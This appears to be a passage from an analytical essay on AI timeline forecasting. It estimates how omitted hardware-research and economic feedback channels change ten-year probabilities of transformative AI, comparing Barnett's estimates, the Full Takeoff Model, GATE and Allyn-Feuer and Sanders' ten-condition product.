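The economic channel may require more money for training than is available. If the largest training run costs $1 billion at the start, it costs $100 billion after five years. After ten years it costs about $320 billion without the economic channel and $10 trillion with it, which is more than 8% of today's world output. If a run can't cost more than 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, the economic channel adds 0.57 orders of magnitude and raises the ten-year probability by 2.3 percentage points. The two channels together then add about one order of magnitude and 4 percentage points.

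| Version of the example | Extra orders of magnitude | Extra percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware research, no delay | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Hardware research, two-year delay | 0.41 | 1.6 |
| Same, but AI quadruples the rate of progress | 1.23 | 4.9 |
| Two-year delay, but AI starts to help in year 8 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Economic channel, no limit on spending | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Economic channel, run costs at most 1% of world output | 0.57 | 2.3 |
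| Economic channel, no limit, starting in year 8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

All these figures leave out the benefit of software researchers using the extra compute to run more experiments. If each extra order of magnitude of compute led to half an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress by year 10, every figure in the table would be 50% larger.

### What an order of magnitude is worth

A constant 4 points per order implies that the requirement is equally likely to lie anywhere across 25 orders of magnitude. Most forecasters have a narrower range in mind. Matthew Barnett, a GATE contributor, centred his 2023 estimate on 10³² operations using that year's algorithms, with a standard deviation of three orders. The next table applies this spread to the example. The last two columns show the smaller and larger combined gains calculated above.

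| Effective compute in year 10, relative to the median requirement | Probability without the channels | With 1 extra order | With 1.9 extra orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 orders below | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 orders below | 5% | 9% | 15% |
| 2 orders below | 25% | 37% | 49% |
| Equal | 50% | 63% | 74% |
| 4 orders above | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The same omission can therefore change the ten-year probability by about 1 percentage point or by more than 20. The change is largest for someone who already puts that probability near 50%.

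The table treats the extra orders as a fixed amount, but they depend on how capable AI has become. If the requirement is very high, AI in year 6 may be too weak to design better chips or earn much, and the channels add almost nothing. If it is low, the world may reach it before the channels have had time to act. Most of the effect comes from cases in between, where AI is useful by about year 6 but still falls short of the milestone in year 8 or 9. The larger differences in the table are therefore probably too large.

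### Fast, moderate and stalled software

Software progress largely determines how much time the other channels have to affect the result. Suppose the milestone is four orders of magnitude away at the start of year 6. Without the extra channels, hardware and spending together add 0.237 orders a year. With the extra channels, spending growth stays at 0.4 orders a year, and the rate of chip improvement doubles after two years.

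| Software progress | Time to milestone without the channels | With the channels | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, 2 orders a year | 1.8 years | 1.6 years | 0.2 years |
| Moderate, 0.5 orders a year | 5.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| Stalled, 0.1 orders a year | 11.9 years | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |

With fast software, the milestone arrives in year 7 with or without the channels. Leaving out the hardware channel has no effect because the milestone arrives before the first improved chips, and leaving out the economic channel delays it by about ten weeks. With stalled software, the channels bring the milestone forward by more than six years, but it still arrives a few months after the end of year 10. The channels change whether the milestone arrives within ten years only in the moderate case.

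If the three cases were equally likely, the median would move by 1.8 years, while the slowest third of outcomes would move by more than six. An error in the slow part of a distribution can be several times as large as the error in its median, which is why Lifland's correction for the missing channels mainly affected takeoffs longer than a year. The effect on a ten-year probability depends on where year 10 falls in the forecaster's distribution. The missing channels could matter a lot if the median is four years away, because year 10 is then in the slow part. With a median 30 years away, year 10 is in the fast part, where software drives most of the progress.

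A milestone that requires physical work is different, because even very fast software can't reach it alone. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) considers a world where AI does about a tenth of all human work. If robots do 800 billion hours of this a year and each lasts 20,000 hours, factories must make 40 million robots annually. Starting from 10,000 a year, that takes 12 doublings. If output doubles once a year, the doublings take 12 years after suitable AI exists, so the milestone can't be reached within ten. If robots help build robot factories and output doubles every six months, they take six years. A model without the chip production channel, or some equivalent for robots, can't represent the difference between these two cases.

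### Published medians don't isolate the channels

Biological Anchors has no feedback and gave a median of 2050. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE have some feedback and gave medians of 2040 and 2034, respectively. The differences between these medians may not be the effect of adding channels.

Comparing the dates from different models doesn't measure the effect of the channels they omit. GATE leaves out automated research, while the Full Takeoff Model includes AI's help with both software and hardware research, yet GATE's date for full automation is six years earlier. If that gap measured the effect of AI's help with research, the help would have delayed full automation.

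The models differ in many other ways. Cotra forecast transformative AI, Davidson's model dates the point at which AI could do all cognitive tasks, and GATE assumes AI will eventually do every task, including physical ones. Each model started from the data available when it was built, between 2020 and 2025. GATE also assumes an investor who can see the future and use all the world's AI chips for one training run. The 2050 date is the median of a probability distribution, whereas 2040 comes from one run of the Full Takeoff Model with Davidson's preferred inputs. His 10,000 simulations had a median of 2043.

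Changing a model's inputs can move its projected date as far as adding channels can. A later update of the Full Takeoff Model kept the same channels but replaced two inputs. In the original, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while newer data showed about 12-fold growth. That change alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The update also assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied a much lower training requirement. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. The 2.5% figure was hard to support with evidence, but the results show that starting data can account for most of a 12-year difference.

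Barnett reported a better comparison, because it used the same model with the same inputs. Full automation came around 2040 with Davidson's default settings and in 2053 with the effects of partial automation switched off. The gap of about 13 years is the effect of AI's help before full automation, but it combines software with the other channels. Both dates were more than ten years away in 2023, so neither run reached full automation within a decade.

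Converting the two dates into ten-year probabilities requires an assumption about uncertainty. Here, the true wait has an 80% chance of falling between 0.36 and 2.8 times the central estimate, and its logarithm follows a bell curve. A central wait of 17 years then gives a 25% chance within ten years, and a central wait of 30 years gives 8%, so all the feedback in the model adds 17 percentage points. This probably overstates the effect, since feedback has less time to act in the simulations that finish early. Sensitivity tests suggest that software matters more than hardware in this model, so the hardware and economic channels might account for less than half of the 17 points. That would be similar to the 4 to 8 points in the first example, although both calculations depend on assumed spreads.

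### Two per cent or 28 per cent by 2030?

In Barnett's framework, forecasts with and without feedback give very different probabilities for the same year. In May 2023, he estimated the training requirement for transformative AI and extended past growth in spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency until they met it. He acknowledged that this was conservative, because AI that enlarged the economy could speed up all three trends. He defined the arrival of transformative AI as a year in which world output or energy use rose at least 30% above its previous peak, or in which fewer than a billion people remained alive.

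Barnett's own forecast, which also allowed for delays, gave about a 2% chance of reaching the milestone before 2030. One reader pointed out that an aggressive set of Full Takeoff simulations gave about 28%. Those simulations used a median requirement of 10³¹ operations, a tenth of Barnett's.

When the reader asked about the 14-fold difference, Barnett said his biggest disagreement was that the takeoff model assumes no regulation, war or deliberate delay, and makes no allowance for being wrong. He also thought robots were too limited to become highly capable in a few years. He didn't attribute the difference mainly to feedback. He said that with a training requirement closer to his own, the takeoff model predicted that growth would first exceed 30% a year in about 2032. Adding four years for robots gave 2036, consistent with his view that transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years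 if nothing delayed it.

The reader replied that delays couldn't explain such a large gap. If there was at least a 20% chance of no serious delay, and the takeoff simulations were right in that case, the probability by 2030 should be at least 0.2 × 28%, or about 6%. The reader added that doubts about the model should also raise a figure as low as 2%, because a model can be wrong in either direction. Barnett agreed that 3–6% would have been more reasonable. He changed the published figure to 5% and later to 18%, but said the second change mostly reflected the limits of the tool he used to draw the distribution.

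The reader also questioned whether fast progress needed robots or new factories. AI could improve algorithms and help with the later stages of chip design while companies switched existing factories to AI chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, used only about 0.5% of the world's most advanced silicon wafers, so diverting capacity from phones and laptops could in theory have raised production about 100-fold with no construction delay. That would be more than both channels add in the first example. But it can happen only once, and AI companies have taken some of that capacity since 2023.

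The 26-point difference is therefore a poor measure of what Barnett's framework left out. It also reflects the lower training requirement, the different milestone, and his allowances for robots and political delay. A forecast of 2% holds only if any overlooked route to the milestone is very unlikely. If omitted feedback has even a 10% chance of bringing AI to the milestone in time, including it adds almost 10 points.

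### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a much lower probability for a more demanding milestone. They define transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale. They argue that ten conditions must hold for this to happen by 2043, and they estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had been met.

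| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running the equivalent of one worker costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Human regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
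| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The period was about 20 years, so a ten-year figure on the same assumptions would be lower still.

The paper considers the chip production channel. Its estimate for chips and power covers seven equally likely levels of demand, from under 100,000 wafers to over a billion. The chance of meeting demand is 98% at the two lowest levels, 34% for ten million wafers, 3% for 100 million and below 1% beyond that. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say these figures allow for some speed-up from AI. They don't expect more because factories and power plants take years to build, and AI capable of transforming manufacturing would probably appear late in the period.

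Suppose the estimates were far too pessimistic, and AI raised the chance of success to 80% for ten million wafers, 34% for 100 million and 3% for a billion. The average chance would rise from 46% to 57%, and the final probability from 0.4% to 0.5%. Even certain success with chips and power would raise the final probability only to 0.9%, because the forecast also multiplies the probabilities of many other doubtful steps.

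Critics of the paper objected that AI progress would affect many of the steps at once. AI that can do research could improve algorithms, make AI cheaper to run, and help design robots and chips. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed, so better-than-expected progress at one step can make up for a shortfall at another. As an illustration, if AI research help raised the first five probabilities to 80%, 70%, 40%, 80% and 70% and the last five stayed the same, the product would be 4.7%, about 12 times the original.

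Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their probabilities are conditional, so they already allow for such connections. Allowing for them can require much higher probabilities for later steps. Suppose AI either speeds up all research greatly or doesn't, with equal probability. In the first case each of five steps has a 90% chance of success, and in the second each has 20%. The first step has a 55% chance overall. Its success is evidence that AI is speeding up research, so the correct conditional probabilities for the next four are about 77%, 87%, 89% and 90%, and the chance of all five is 30%. Using 55% for every step would give 5%. Their later probabilities don't rise like this, though they could reasonably answer that some later steps are much harder.

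Another critic noted that the list has five events that could derail progress and none that could accelerate it, and proposed three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by AI that is brilliant but expensive to run, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. The last two are versions of the research and economic channels. If each of the three had a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world otherwise not on track, their combined chance would be about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. One of the paper's authors agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

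These percentages are hard to defend as estimates, though. In a world not on track, progress might be decades behind, and a boom would have to make up the whole delay. The paper also gives a substantive reason for doubting fast feedback. If AI did half the work at a company with 400 employees, those employees would do the work of 800, but the company would still need chips for experiments. And if the first human-level AI takes at least 3 × 10³⁰ operations to train, only weaker AI can help build the computers that train it.

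The disagreement is therefore mostly about what AI can do before it reaches human level, which Davidson's effective FLOP gap is also meant to capture. If weaker systems are much less useful than their test scores suggest, the reply to the critics is strong.

### Errors that offset one another

A model that omits the hardware and economic channels usually omits obstacles too. In the first example, the two channels raised a forecast from 20% to 27.6%. If there is also a 30% chance that regulation prevents AI from reaching the milestone by year 10, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume for 2043, the forecast falls to 19% (27.6% × 0.7). This is close to the original 20%, which ignored both the channels and regulation.

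Limits on data could reduce the gain. Barnett notes that under the usual scaling laws, developers should increase a model's size and its training data at about the same rate. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so an extra 1.9 orders of magnitude of compute calls for 0.95 orders of magnitude more data, or about nine times as much. Barnett expected enough text to be available and thought developers could also use images, video and AI-generated data, but he considered shortages more likely for specialised tasks and robots. If a shortage halved the value of the extra compute, the channels would raise the forecast from 20% to about 24%, and regulation would lower it to 17%.

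The economic channel adds 6 points in the example only because spending slows in year 6 in the model without it. If a modeller instead extends the earlier spending trend through year 10, the forecast already includes those 6 points, even if the model contains no link between revenue and chips. Adding a revenue loop would then count them twice. Leaving both channels out of such a model lowers the ten-year probability by only the 1.6 points from delayed hardware research.

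Other bottlenecks act within the software channel, such as the retraining time that the AI Futures Project added to its model in August (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). That update estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted. The forecasts in *AI 2027* have so far been slightly too fast, even though it left out feedback from hardware. This is some evidence that other errors outweighed the missing channels in the first year or so, but it is little evidence about later years, when better chips and new factories would begin to matter.

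The errors also stop offsetting one another when the forecast's period or assumptions change. A 30% chance of prohibitive regulation lowers five-year and ten-year forecasts by the same proportion, but the hardware channels have hardly begun by year 5. A model that omits both could therefore give a probability that is too high for five years, roughly right for ten and too low for fifteen. In forecasts that assume no regulation, such as the AI Futures Project's, leaving out regulation isn't an error, so it can't offset the omission of a hardware channel. On that assumption, the right figure in the example would be almost 28%, not 20%.
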